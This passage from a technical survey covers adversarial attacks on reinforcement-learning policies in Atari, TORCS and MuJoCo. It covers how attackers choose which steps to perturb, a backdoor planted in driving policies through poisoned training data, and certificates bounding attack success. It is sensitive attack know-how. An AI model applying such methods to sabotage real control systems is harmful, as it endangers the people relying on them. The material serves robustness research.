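The preference and entropy rules both assume that a policy is most confident when its choice matters most. One can test this by comparing attacks on confident steps with the same number of attacks on random steps. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) did so in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, using policies trained to imitate another policy's driving in the game Car Racing. During training, they planted a backdoor that made the car accelerate when a small patch appeared in the image. The attacker could show the patch at 100 steps.

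| Patch | No attack | 100 random steps | 100 low-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Grey noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Low-entropy steps were clearly better targets than random ones, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The attacker using the entropy rule skipped every step at which the policy was already about to accelerate. Without a patch, Kalra and colleagues' policies chose to accelerate in roughly a quarter to a third of images, so a similar share of the random attacks probably changed nothing. The attacker using the entropy rule also attacked the first 100 steps that qualified, which may have put many attacks close together, while random attacks were spread over the episode. The average of −4,732 is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 1,179 over 100 episodes, so the results must have varied enormously between episodes.

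Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption more directly in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the true criticality of a step as the average loss of return when the policy takes n random actions in a row from that step. They estimated it in Pong and the shooting game Beamrider by replaying each game many times from the same point, then compared it with scores adapted from Lin and colleagues' preference. The score was the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities for an A3C policy, and between the highest and lowest Q-values for APE-X, a variant of DQN.

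They describe the relationship between score and criticality as noisy and weak. In Beamrider, many steps with the highest scores had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, the A3C network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with middling scores, even though the policy won nearly every point. A policy's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to which steps matter, even when the policy plays almost perfectly.

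The scores did contain some useful information. Just before the A3C policy died in Beamrider, its score was in the top 5 per cent in 47 per cent of cases. For APE-X, the figure was 22 per cent. If the score were unrelated to danger, both figures would be about 5 per cent.

The length of the disturbance also changed which steps mattered. For the A3C policy in Beamrider, a single random action had little effect unless the step's score was above 5, but 16 random actions in a row caused noticeable losses even at steps with a score of 1. An attacker who can disturb more steps can therefore do harm from states where a single mistake would be harmless, and a rule that scores one action at a time is likely to miss those states.

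### When the assumption fails

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, point out that training for return alone may produce an almost deterministic policy, which makes every state appear critical. The policy's preference is then close to 1 and its entropy close to 0 at every step, so an attacker can't use either measure to choose which steps to attack. They used a training method that also rewards randomness, which encourages a policy to be decisive only where its choice affects the return. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can exploit details of the environment to appear more random than its behaviour is.

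Equivalent actions cause the opposite error. Kos and Song checked the six actions in Pong and found only three different effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. A policy might give each of two "up" actions a probability of 0.5, as in state B of the table. A preference threshold of 0.6 would skip this step even though the policy moves up with probability 1. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before computing the score solves this problem.

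A policy may also seem indifferent when only one action is dangerous. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn of the wheel could still send the car into a wall. Suppose five actions have a Q-value of 100 and the sixth has 0. The softmax gives state D, with a preference of 0.20 and an entropy of 0.90, so both rules would probably skip it. But a forced-action attacker could make the policy lose 100 points with one attack. In the earlier example, where only one point was at stake, the preference was slightly higher, at 0.22. The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, which Grushin and colleagues used for APE-X, ranks these two states correctly.

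Averaging over random actions understates the danger as well. In state D, a random action loses only 16.7 points on average, because five of the six choices are safe. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calls a state critical if a random action there causes a large loss. This definition doesn't rely on confidence, but it could miss a state with a single fatal action.

Low confidence can even be a better sign of a critical state than high confidence. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, treats high entropy as the mark of a critical state, on the assumption that agents are less certain about decisions with large consequences. The two assumptions suit different policies. A policy that has mastered a simple game is confident when the ball arrives, but a policy facing a hard problem may be least confident at the decisive moment. An attack can also push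 a policy into situations that were rare in training, where its confidence may be a poor guide to which steps are critical.

An observation attacker gains nothing from attacking an important step if no allowed perturbation can change the action. Changing a strongly preferred action usually takes a larger perturbation, so an attacker with a small ε may waste attacks on the steps where the policy is most confident. Li and colleagues note that some attacks meant to stay hidden do the opposite, targeting steps where the Q-values differ little. The action is then easier to change, but changing it may also matter less. A good rule would estimate both how much harm a wrong action would do and whether the attacker can induce it.

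### Why the result is only an upper bound

An attacker who chooses steps by a rule may not find the smallest set that makes the policy fail, so the number of steps used in a successful attack is only an upper bound on k*. A failed attack gives no bound, because a different choice of steps might have succeeded.

A rule can find the minimum number of attacked steps when each attack makes the policy lose a separate point. In an idealised Pong match where one attacked step loses one rally, for example, the attacker only needs to identify one decisive step in each rally. When attacks must combine to cause a failure, even exact Q-values are not enough to find the minimum. In the cliff example, the Q-values at the walker's starting cell are all equal, so an attacker waiting for a large difference between them would never begin, although the minimum, k*, is 3.

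The threshold also affects the bound, because a low threshold includes unnecessary steps and a high one may exclude a step the attack requires. Li and colleagues criticise such rules for relying on thresholds set by hand. A tester can instead try many thresholds and keep the smallest number of attacked steps that causes failure.

In a deterministic simulator, the tester can then try leaving out some of the attacks. Six attacked steps have only 64 subsets, so the tester can try them all. The 27 steps in the PPO2 example have about 134 million, so removing one attack at a time is more practical. Leaving out an early attack changes the later states, so the tester must recompute the perturbations that follow. The smallest subset that still causes failure gives a tighter upper bound on k*, but k* may be even lower if the best attack uses steps that the rule never selected.

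## Choosing steps by prediction, learning and consecutive windows

Scoring each step by the policy's confidence can't detect two mistakes that do harm only together. To find them, an attacker has to estimate what would happen after an attack. Lin and colleagues made an early attempt with the "enchanting attack", in which the attacker plans a series of actions that ends in a chosen bad state and perturbs the observations to make the policy follow it. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute its low success rate to the difficulty of predicting and controlling a policy over many steps. They instead propose either predicting only two or three steps ahead or training an adversary.

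### Comparing the outcomes of short attacks

For the prediction method, the attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. During the episode, the attacker does the following at each step t:

1. Predict the state M steps later if the policy runs undisturbed.
2. List every possible sequence of actions for the next N steps, where N is at most M. For each sequence, predict the state M steps later, with the policy choosing its own actions again after the first N.
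3. Compare each attacked outcome s′ with the undisturbed outcome s by computing |T(s′) − T(s)|, where T measures how dangerous a state is.
4. If this divergence exceeds a threshold Δ, perturb the observations at the next N steps to cause those actions. Otherwise, do nothing and repeat the calculation at the next step.

The attacker has to design T for each task. Sun and colleagues first tried the predicted reward, but it became inaccurate as the number of predicted steps grew. For TORCS, a car racing simulator, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road. For Pong and Breakout, they multiplied the distance between the ball and the paddle by the probability that the ball reaches the edge the paddle defends.

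Because step 3 takes an absolute value, the attacker could use its budget on attacks that help the policy. For example, the divergence is also large when a car is near the edge of the road and an attack would steer it back to the centre. This should be rare when a competent policy keeps the car near the centre, but using a signed difference would prevent it.

The method is practical only for very short attacks. In TORCS, the attacker compared 200 steering angles, which gives 200 sequences for one attacked step, 40,000 for two and 320 billion for five. The method also needs a lot of data, as the prediction models learned from about 20 million frames that the researchers collected while the victim policies were in training. For the Atari games, the models predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image, because the image does not directly give values such as the ball's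 position.

### One attacked step in TORCS

The TORCS victim was a policy that controlled only the steering and was trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions. Sun and colleagues limited the attacker to one step and had it predict three steps ahead, because a wrong turn of the wheel usually takes a few steps to show its effect. In one example, the attacker waited at step 36 because no steering angle would have done enough harm. It attacked at step 64, when it predicted that one angle would take the car far off course by step 67.

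When the researchers tried the same attacks in the simulator, 81.5 per cent of the predictions about which ones would cause a crash were correct. They then attacked the policy for 2,000 episodes with various values of the threshold Δ. Attacking one step was most harmful when Δ was about 0.82, and usually made the car collide or lose control.

A successful attack normally gives only an upper bound on k*. But a policy that drives safely when undisturbed has a k* of at least 1, so k* is exactly 1 for this kind of attacker in the episodes where one attacked step caused a crash.

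Sun and colleagues give no per-step bound ε on their perturbations, which they compute with Carlini and Wagner's method. They describe this method as 100 per cent successful at changing a network's output, so their count of attacked steps is close to a forced-action count and could be higher under a tight bound. Fan and colleagues' driving tests did have a per-step bound, and even four attacked steps often failed to cause a collision. The simulator and the policy were also different, so the bound may explain only part of this gap.

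Sun and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' preference rule in TORCS. The rule requires a probability for each action, so they used A3C to train another policy, which chose among seven steering angles. The preference rule needed about 80 attacked steps, 20 per cent of a 400-step episode, to do as much damage as one step chosen by prediction.

The plots of one drive show why. The prediction method favoured steps 105 to 135, where the car was unstable near a corner. The preference rule favoured steps 65 to 95, on a straight stretch. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy could earn more reward on the straight and so strongly preferred one action there, although a brief error on a straight road is easy to correct.

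Many of the 80 attacks may also have been unnecessary, because the preference rule attacks every step that passes its threshold.

### Two or three attacked steps per ball

Sun and colleagues attacked A3C policies in Pong and Breakout, increasing the number of consecutive attacked steps until the paddle missed the ball. This took at least two steps. The number depends on the policy and the setup, since Lin and colleagues showed a Pong rally in which one perturbation was enough.

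The other method trains an adversary, so it doesn't need a hand-made measure of danger. The adversary receives the current state and outputs a number p and a target action for the victim. If p is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to cause that action. The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's reward. A counter blocks any attack beyond the cap N, whereas the CartPole adversary of Behzadan and Hsu could exceed its cap but then received a higher penalty.

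Like the CartPole adversary, this one doesn't receive the number of attacks it has left, so it can't plan to save them for later. As printed, the algorithm also keeps recording the adversary's decisions after the counter starts blocking them. The training data then include states where the adversary chose to attack but nothing happened, which may mislead it about how well attacks work in those states. Training a separate adversary for each cap, as Sun and colleagues did for caps of one to five, reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

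The table gives the smallest number of attacked steps with which each method had a comparable effect on the two games.

| Game | Prediction | Trained adversary | Preference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An ideal adversary limited to two attacked steps could copy the attack found by prediction, so the trained adversary's count of three is too high by at least one. The cause is imperfect training, since the adversary has to discover by trial and error what the prediction method finds by listing all the options.

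These counts cover one "life cycle", apparently the time until the policy loses a ball. Sun and colleagues also express the preference rule's counts as attack rates of 9.0 per cent in Pong and 4.5 per cent in Breakout, which implies cycles of about 67 and 111 steps. Losing a full Pong match 21 to 0 takes 42 attacked steps at two per point, and ending a five-life Breakout game takes ten at two per life.

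The paper's introduction contrasts two attacked steps with the 25 per cent of all steps that Lin and colleagues reported. These figures can't be compared, because the first is a count per ball and the second is a share of a whole episode, averaged over five games and two training methods. With the same cycle lengths for both methods, prediction attacks about 3 per cent of steps in Pong and 1.8 per cent in Breakout, while Lin and colleagues' method attacks about 9 and 4.5 per cent. Prediction therefore needs a third to two fifths as many attacked steps, a solid improvement but a much smaller one than the introduction suggests.

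### Few steps in simulated robots

Sun and colleagues also trained adversaries against PPO policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, and three that involve legged robots: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah and Walker2d (two legs each). They trained each adversary on eight million frames and averaged test results over 20 random seeds. They looked for the number of attacked steps that reduced the return "significantly", but set no threshold for this.

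They estimate that a step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five attacked steps take only about 20 milliseconds. In the standard versions of these tasks, steps are longer and vary in length. The last column assumes these standard lengths and consecutive attacked steps.

| Task | Attacked steps | Length of a step | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 2 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.008 s | 0.008 s |
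| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.05 s | 0.25 s |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.008 s | 0.024 s |

Walker2d needed more attacked steps than InvertedPendulum, but they lasted less than a third as long in total. In CartPole, five forced pushes can make the pole fall from an upright start. That is more than twice the count for InvertedPendulum, but the pushes last 0.1 seconds in total, about as long as the attacked steps in InvertedPendulum.

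HalfCheetah may have needed the most attacked steps because its episodes continue whatever position the robot is in. In the standard versions of the other tasks, the episode ends when Hopper or Walker2d falls or when the pole tips over, so the policy loses all its future reward after one fall. In HalfCheetah, the attacker has to do lasting damage, for example by turning the robot onto its back. Otherwise the robot will start running again and the policy will recover most of its return.

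### Learning which steps are worth the penalty

A trained adversary can also learn only when to attack and leave the perturbation to a standard method. Yu, Chen and Lin (2023) trained such an attacker in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*. At each step it either attacks or waits. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus a penalty λ for each attack, and this penalty is the only limit on the number of attacks.

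They illustrate the need for learning with a small decision tree. A policy makes three decisions, going left or right each time, and receives a reward at the end. An attack reverses one decision. These are the final rewards for some choices of attack:

| Attacked decisions | Final reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Third only | −1 |
| Second and third | −1 |
| First and third | −10 |

With a budget of two attacks, the attacker does best to attack the first and third decisions. At the first decision, both directions have the same value, 0.81, because the policy can reach a reward of 1 either way. The preference is therefore zero, so a rule based on it does not attack there. But one of the two branches contains a reward of −10, which becomes reachable if the attacker attacks again later. Q-values do not reflect this danger because they are calculated for undisturbed play after the current step.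 The preference rule and Kos and Song's value rule both choose the second and third decisions, and the attack on the second is wasted.

Yu and colleagues claim that for every binding cap B on the number of attacks, some penalty λ per attack leads to the same optimal attack. But their proof uses the average number of attacks rather than the number in each episode, and their tree is a counterexample for B = 1. Two attacks lower the reward by 11 in total, so making two is best if λ is below 5.5, making none is best if λ is above 5.5, and no value of λ makes one attack the best choice.

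In the tree experiment, the trained attacker made no attacks at λ = 10 and found the best pair at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, as this calculation predicts.

### Results on Atari

The main experiments used publicly available DQN policies for five Atari games. The attacker, also a DQN, computed perturbations with FGSM at ε = 0.01. It could alter only the newest of the four images that the policy receives. With probability 0.25, the game repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so some successful perturbations had no effect at first.

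Yu and colleagues trained attackers for four of the games on 200 million frames, the same number used to train the victims. They then tested other ways of choosing which steps to attack at the same attack rate. Each attack figure in the table is an average return over ten episodes.

| Game | Attack rate | No attack | Random steps | High value | Strong preference | Learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
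| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 11,057 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in all four games. The averages for Space Invaders are imprecise, with a standard deviation of 754 for random steps, so the increase from 1,063 to 1,292 is probably chance. In Pong, the high-value rule did no better than random timing, although Kos and Song had found it very effective in the same game. Their policy was trained with A3C instead of DQN, and they perturbed the whole input, so the difference could have several causes. It is consistent with the suspicion that high value alone is a poor reason to attack.

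In games such as Riverraid, a policy that scores so little has probably lost its lives early, so the same attack rate means fewer attacked steps. The learned attacker's advantage may therefore be larger when measured in attacked steps than it appears in the table.

The Pong rate can be roughly compared with the counts per ball. If a lost match lasted 1,000 steps, 3.9 per cent would be 39 attacked steps, or slightly fewer than two for each of the 21 points. The prediction method of Sun and colleagues needed two per ball. The results are encouragingly close, although the match length is an assumption and the policies and perturbation limits differed.

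Training the attacker for longer also reduced the number of attacked steps. After ten million frames, the Pong attacker needed to attack 5.3 per cent of steps to bring the return down to −20.5. After full training, it attacked only 3.9 per cent and brought the return to the minimum. A better or longer-trained attacker might need even fewer attacked steps.

After the short training, results in other games were erratic. In Riverraid, an attacker with λ = 1 attacked 35 per cent of steps, and the policy's return was 407. With λ = 0.001, the attacker attacked 92 per cent of steps, but the return was 616. The best possible attacker would not do less harm with more attacks, so the higher return must come from imperfect training, FGSM sometimes causing a harmless action, or chance variation over ten episodes.

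The penalty λ is hard to choose. Yu and colleagues recommend starting near the average loss per step that an attacker could cause, which is the difference between the normal and the lowest possible return, divided by the episode length. They acknowledge that the relationship between λ and a budget is not easy to calculate.

The attacker learned to choose different steps from those that either rule would choose. In Pong and Space Invaders, the chosen steps had a wide range of values and preferences, not only the highest ones, so the attacker had learned something about the games that can't be reduced to a single threshold.

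The advantage mostly disappeared with black-box access, where the attacker computed perturbations on a substitute policy trained from a different random start. In Pong, the attacker still reduced the return to −17.2 by attacking 3.1 per cent of steps. In Seaquest, attacking 39 per cent of steps left a return of 1,252, almost the same as without an attack. Outside Pong, no method was more effective than random timing.

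Yu and colleagues conclude that key steps do not transfer easily between policies. However, they also observed more failed attacks with black-box access, which could produce the same result, because a perturbation that doesn't change the victim's action has no effect however well it is timed. Forcing the action at the steps learned on the substitute would show whether the timing or the perturbation was the problem.

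### Short consecutive windows

An attacker who chooses steps freely must be able to interfere at any moment, stop, and interfere again a few steps later. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic in many situations and object that such attacks often need complex, slow computations. Their attack, SequΛ, can perturb the policy's observations only during one short window of consecutive steps. It uses ideas from attacks on critical moments to do as much damage as possible within that window.

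Krish and Rahmati tested their attack on MuJoCo robots with continuous states and actions. They report that attacking during brief windows of consecutive steps drastically reduced performance and was as effective as attacking at scattered steps. They also found situations in which attacks at scattered key moments did too little harm. An earlier paper, *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had also proposed a timed attack for continuous control, on the grounds that existing ways of choosing steps lacked a theoretical basis.

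An attack that can target any steps can also target consecutive ones. If it targets scattered steps and does worse than an attack on the same number of consecutive steps, it must have missed a better set of steps.

A method that ranks steps separately may choose three steps that each look important but are far enough apart for the policy to recover between them, as the retreating walkers near the cliff do. Similarly, one disturbed step may tilt a robot's body slightly, and the next few undisturbed steps may correct the tilt.

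The damage may be equal because the most harmful steps occur together, so that limiting the attacker to one window barely reduces the damage. Alternatively, the scattered attacks in the comparison may have been far from the best possible. Telling these explanations apart would require an exhaustive search for the best scattered attack, at least for two or three attacked steps.

Windows are far easier to search because an episode contains so few of them. A tester with a simulator can try every starting point for windows of one step, then two, then three, until the failure condition occurs. The length of the first window that causes failure is an upper bound on k*, and it is also the length of the shortest uninterrupted disturbance that makes the policy fail.

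The prediction method in TORCS, Pong and Breakout also attacks consecutive steps. The low number of attacked steps it needs, together with the results of Krish and Rahmati, suggests that one short burst is often enough to cause a single failure such as a crash or a missed ball.

### Trying one attack at every step

Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, limited each simulated episode to a single attacked step. They used CyberStrike, their own strategy game, in which the policy controls four hackers who must map an enemy network and break into its nodes until they reach a target. A hacker who attacks a defended node is out for the rest of the episode.

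At each recorded state, the researchers used FGSM to alter one piece of the policy's input, such as whether one node defends another. If the policy's action changed, they played the episode to its end without further attacks and compared the result with the unattacked episode. They measured harm mainly by the number of enemy nodes left at the end.

Attacks on one DQN policy did the most damage when they changed the information about whether node 3 defends node 2. On average, changing it at steps 10 and 15 increased the number of surviving enemy nodes the most, while changing it at steps 0 and 1 tended to reduce that number, which helped the policy.

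The damage curve never rises because its attacker can choose not to attack. A test that forces an attack at a fixed step can easily improve the return, particularly if the policy's usual action there is a mistake. Average harm per step is also a poor guide to k*, because a step with low average harm may include the one state in which a single attack always loses the game.

Applying the same procedure to every step of an episode tests whether k* is 1. If any single attack causes the failure condition, k* is 1; otherwise, it is at least 2 for the perturbations tested. Bissey and colleagues tested only single attacks because computing time grows exponentially with the number of attacks in a chain. Even for single attacks, they ran only a sample of the possible simulations.

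### Recent attacks that disturb every step

Some recent attacks use timing without limiting the number of attacked steps. The time-correlated attack of He and colleagues perturbs the observation at every step, so its attack rate is 100 per cent. It computes each perturbation from earlier states, actions and perturbations over several time spans, to make successive perturbations work together.

In the Breakout tests that also included the preference rule, this attack left the DQN policy with an average return of 6.6 with white-box access and 28 with black-box access. It left the PPO policy with 6.9 and 20, respectively. All four returns are far below those under FGSM, which also attacked every step, so coordination over time made a clear difference.

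These results help locate the end of the damage curve, where the attacker may use every step, but they don't show how few steps would suffice. Qu and colleagues' earlier single-pixel attack, for example, needed only about six frames to ruin another Breakout policy's play. Testing a time-correlated attack with a cap on attacked steps would be useful because it could show whether coordination also lowers the number of steps needed or only the return.

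An attack can also be called "selective" because it chooses which inputs to change, rather than which steps to attack. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, STAR, which perturbs the policy's observation at each step. In the paper's opening example, a four-wheeled robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over all the robot's inputs caused only small detours, while one of the same size concentrated on the forward direction drove the robot into hazards and kept it from the goal.

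STAR also learns to steer the victim towards states where it is more vulnerable. An attacker limited to a few attacked steps could likewise use one to reach a state where the next would do more harm, as the attack on the first decision does in the small tree. But STAR applies perturbations throughout the episode, so its results belong with tests of perturbation size, not with estimates of k*.

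## Total perturbation size and guarantees against every attack

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on k*, and a failed attack gives no bound. A lower bound requires a *certificate*, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push performance below a stated level. If a certificate covers every attack on up to 5 steps and an attack succeeds with 12 steps, k* is between 6 and 12.

Some attack results can be mistaken for guarantees. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives a "worst-case return" of 4,164 for its training method on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,045 and 3,638 for two earlier methods. These are the lowest returns under a single attack, Robust Sarsa, and a stronger attack could lower all three.

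Zhang and colleagues, who devised Robust Sarsa, found that some attacks lower a policy's return far more than others. They trained a PPO policy for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, and its average return was 5,271 without an attack. Under an older attack, based on value estimates from the policy's training, the average was 5,495, which by itself suggests a very robust policy. At the same per-step bound, Robust Sarsa combined with another new attack lowered the average to 884.

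### Adding noise to the observations

One way to obtain a certificate is to add random noise to everything the policy observes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced this method in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far. The method works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a noise level σ and trains the policy with noise of that level.
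2. At each step of an episode, the tester draws a fresh random number for every input from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy receives the observation plus this noise.
3. The tester plays many episodes without an attacker and records how often the policy succeeds, for example by winning the game.
4. From this record, the tester calculates a success probability p that the true one exceeds with high confidence.
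5. A theorem converts p into a minimum success probability against every attack with a total size of at most B.

The tester doesn't have to search for an attack or examine the network's weights. The noise protects the policy because a perturbation much smaller than σ is hard to distinguish from the noise, and the policy has learned to succeed despite that noise.

### Why the proof for images does not carry over

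A similar method already existed for image classifiers. Adding Gaussian noise to an image and to an attacked copy of it gives two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, with centres at most B apart. The overlap between these distributions limits how much an attack can change the probability of each label.

In an episode, the policy's action at step 1 reveals something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use this to choose the perturbation at step 2. For example, the attacker might use its budget at step 2 only if the noise has not already caused a mistake. Together, the attacked observations at the two steps then no longer follow a single shifted Gaussian distribution, so the proof for images does not apply.

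Kumar and colleagues solve this problem by reducing every possible attacker to a much simpler one:

- An attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than the best attacker who makes none, because at least one outcome of the random choices is as harmful as the average.
- In the worst case, the attacker spends the whole budget.
- Consider the last two perturbations of such an attack. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so in the worst case only their combined ℓ2 size matters. One perturbation of that size, at the earlier of the two steps, gives the same limit.
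- Repeating this replacement moves the whole budget to the first step, where it becomes one perturbation of size B to one input.

This reduces the problem to two Gaussian distributions whose centres are B apart. The simple attacker is a proof device and may do no harm to a particular policy.

### The guarantee

If the policy succeeds with a probability of at least p without an attack, its success probability under any attack with a total size of at most B is at least

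Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table shows the guaranteed success probability for several values of p and B.

| Success without an attack (p) | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

More noise increases the ratio of σ to B, but it also makes the task harder and so lowers p. At some noise level, the drop in p outweighs the increase in the ratio.

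The number of test episodes also limits the guarantee. If a policy succeeds in all of 10,000 episodes, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that p is at least 99.97 per cent. The theorem then guarantees success in half of episodes only for budgets up to about 3.4σ, even if the policy never fails.

Kumar and colleagues prove that no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the task. They describe a one-step game in which the policy chooses the right action if one noisy input is below a cut-off. The cut-off is set so that this happens with probability p. An attacker who adds B to that input lowers the success probability to exactly the value in the theorem.

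For tasks with a score instead of a win or loss, they apply the theorem to the probability that the return exceeds each possible value and combine the results into a minimum expected return. In CartPole, this means calculating the probability that the pole is still up at each step. Their version ends after 200 steps. If a policy kept the pole up throughout all 10,000 test episodes, their confidence settings would give these guarantees:

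| Total budget B | Guaranteed average return (maximum 200) |
|---|---|
| σ | 197 |
| 2σ | 175 |
| 3σ | 112 |
| 4σ | 39 |

### Certified and attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed DQN policies in CartPole, in the road-crossing game Freeway and in a one-point version of Pong, which typically lasts about 100 steps. They also tested a DDPG policy in Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley. They estimated the guarantees from 10,000 episodes at 95 per cent confidence.

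For comparison, they attacked policies trained without noise. Against the DQN policies, their attack stops enlarging a perturbation as soon as the action changes, which saves budget for later steps. They tried several thresholds for choosing which steps to attack and used the most harmful one for each budget.

In CartPole and the shortened Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the ordinary policy's return under this attack. The comparison may favor the ordinary policy, because a better attack could lower its return further but could not push the smoothed policy's return below the guarantee.

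The smoothed policies did much better under attack than the theorem guarantees. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too conservative or the attack too weak. Noise makes the policy hard to attack in practice because their attack looks for a perturbation that works on average over 128 noise samples, but the policy acts on a single new sample, for which the perturbation may fail.

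The method did not give a useful guarantee for a full match of Pong. The theorem must hold even for tasks in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas a lost rally in Pong has little effect on the next. If an attacker needs a total perturbation of size m to make the policy lose one rally, it needs about 4.6m to make the policy lose 21, because ℓ2 totals grow with the square root of the number of equal perturbations. The certified B does not grow in the same way, so the guarantee falls further below what the attacker needs as the match gets longer.

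### From total size to attacked steps

A certificate for total size also gives a lower bound on k* if there is a limit on each perturbation. Since k perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most ε have a total of at most ε√k, a certificate for B covers every such attack if

k ≤ (B/ε)²

With B = 1 and ε = 0.25, an ℓ2 certificate covers every attack on up to 16 steps, whichever steps the attacker chooses, so k* is at least 17. With ε = 0.1, the same certificate covers 100 steps. Doubling the certified B quadruples the number of steps. An ℓ1 certificate covers only B/ε steps, or four in the first example.

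The number also depends on how much failure is acceptable. To guarantee a success probability of at least q, the certified budget is

B = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Suppose σ = 0.6, p = 99 per cent and ε = 0.25. If the policy has to succeed in at least half of episodes, B is 1.40 and the guarantee covers 31 attacked steps. Raising that requirement to at least 90 per cent reduces B to 0.63 and the guarantee to six steps.

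This conversion depends on several assumptions:

- **The norm.** The per-step bound has to be an ℓ2 bound. In CartPole, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.25 on all four inputs allows an ℓ2 size of 0.5, so B = 1 covers four steps instead of 16. For an 84-by-84 image, an ℓ∞ bound of one brightness level, 1/255, allows an ℓ2 size of 0.33, and B = 1 covers nine steps.
- **A limit at every step.** Without one, the attacker can use a single perturbation larger than B, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate then says nothing about how many steps an attacker needs.
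- **Memory.** Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each observation only once, when it arrives, so the count is of altered observations, not altered inputs. An attacker who can rewrite the policy's memory is outside the guarantee.
- **The policy and the task.** The result applies to the policy with noise, in the task where the tester measured p. It does not apply to the same network without noise, or to starting positions that the test episodes did not represent.
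- **The failure condition.** A guarantee about average return does not rule out a crash in an individual episode. The tester needs a separate certificate for the probability of a crash.
- **The type of attack.** The noise protects against false observations. It offers no protection against an attacker who replaces the action itself.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound may be far below k*. The certificate for B = 1 must also cover a single perturbation of size 1, which could be much more harmful than 16 perturbations of size 0.25. If perturbations of size 0.25 never change an action that matters, k* is infinite, but the certificate only proves that it is at least 17.

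### Other certificates for the return

*CROP* (2021) also adds Gaussian noise. It calculates how fast the average return can change as the perturbations grow, which gives a lower bound on the average return under attack. A second version bounds a percentile of the return, such as the median, instead of the average.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) criticises *CROP* for assuming an attacker who does not adapt, and reports that *CROP*'s bounds on total return are much looser than those of *ReCePS*. The *ReCePS* method considers the probabilities of all possible noisy episodes. An attack with a limited perturbation can change these probabilities only by a limited amount, and the method searches all changes within that limit for the one that gives the lowest average return. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any minimum it finds is the lowest overall.

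For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues guaranteed higher returns than policy smoothing did, especially in Freeway and at larger budgets. The advantage shrank as the noise increased. They suggest this is because more noise makes returns vary more, so the average is harder to estimate from a limited number of episodes. They used 1,000 episodes to solve the optimisation problem and another 10,000 to calculate the guarantee at 99 per cent confidence.

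*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) keeps the theory of policy smoothing but changes how the policy is trained, to enlarge the certified budget. Under an ℓ2 limit, a 40 per cent larger budget covers about twice as many attacked steps.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) certifies a minimum total reward for an episode without relying on random noise to weaken the attack. It uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of states instead of individual ones. At each step, the method considers all the observations an attacker could cause and finds a set that contains every possible next state. The lowest total reward over these sets is the guaranteed minimum. The calculation uses a model of the environment, so the guarantee depends on how closely the model matches the real task. The sets can also grow at each step to include states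 that no attack could reach, which can make the guaranteed minimum lower than necessary.

### A certificate that counts attacked steps

Most of these certificates cover attacks with a limited perturbation size, but Mu and colleagues also give one for attacks that change a limited number of actions in an episode. They describe it as the first certificate for an ℓ0 limit on actions. Their method adds random noise to the policy's actions instead of its observations, by making the policy take a wrong action with a fixed probability at each step. In CartPole, a higher probability made the policy more robust. Mu and colleagues also compared the guaranteed return with the return under an attack based on Lin and colleagues' preference rule.

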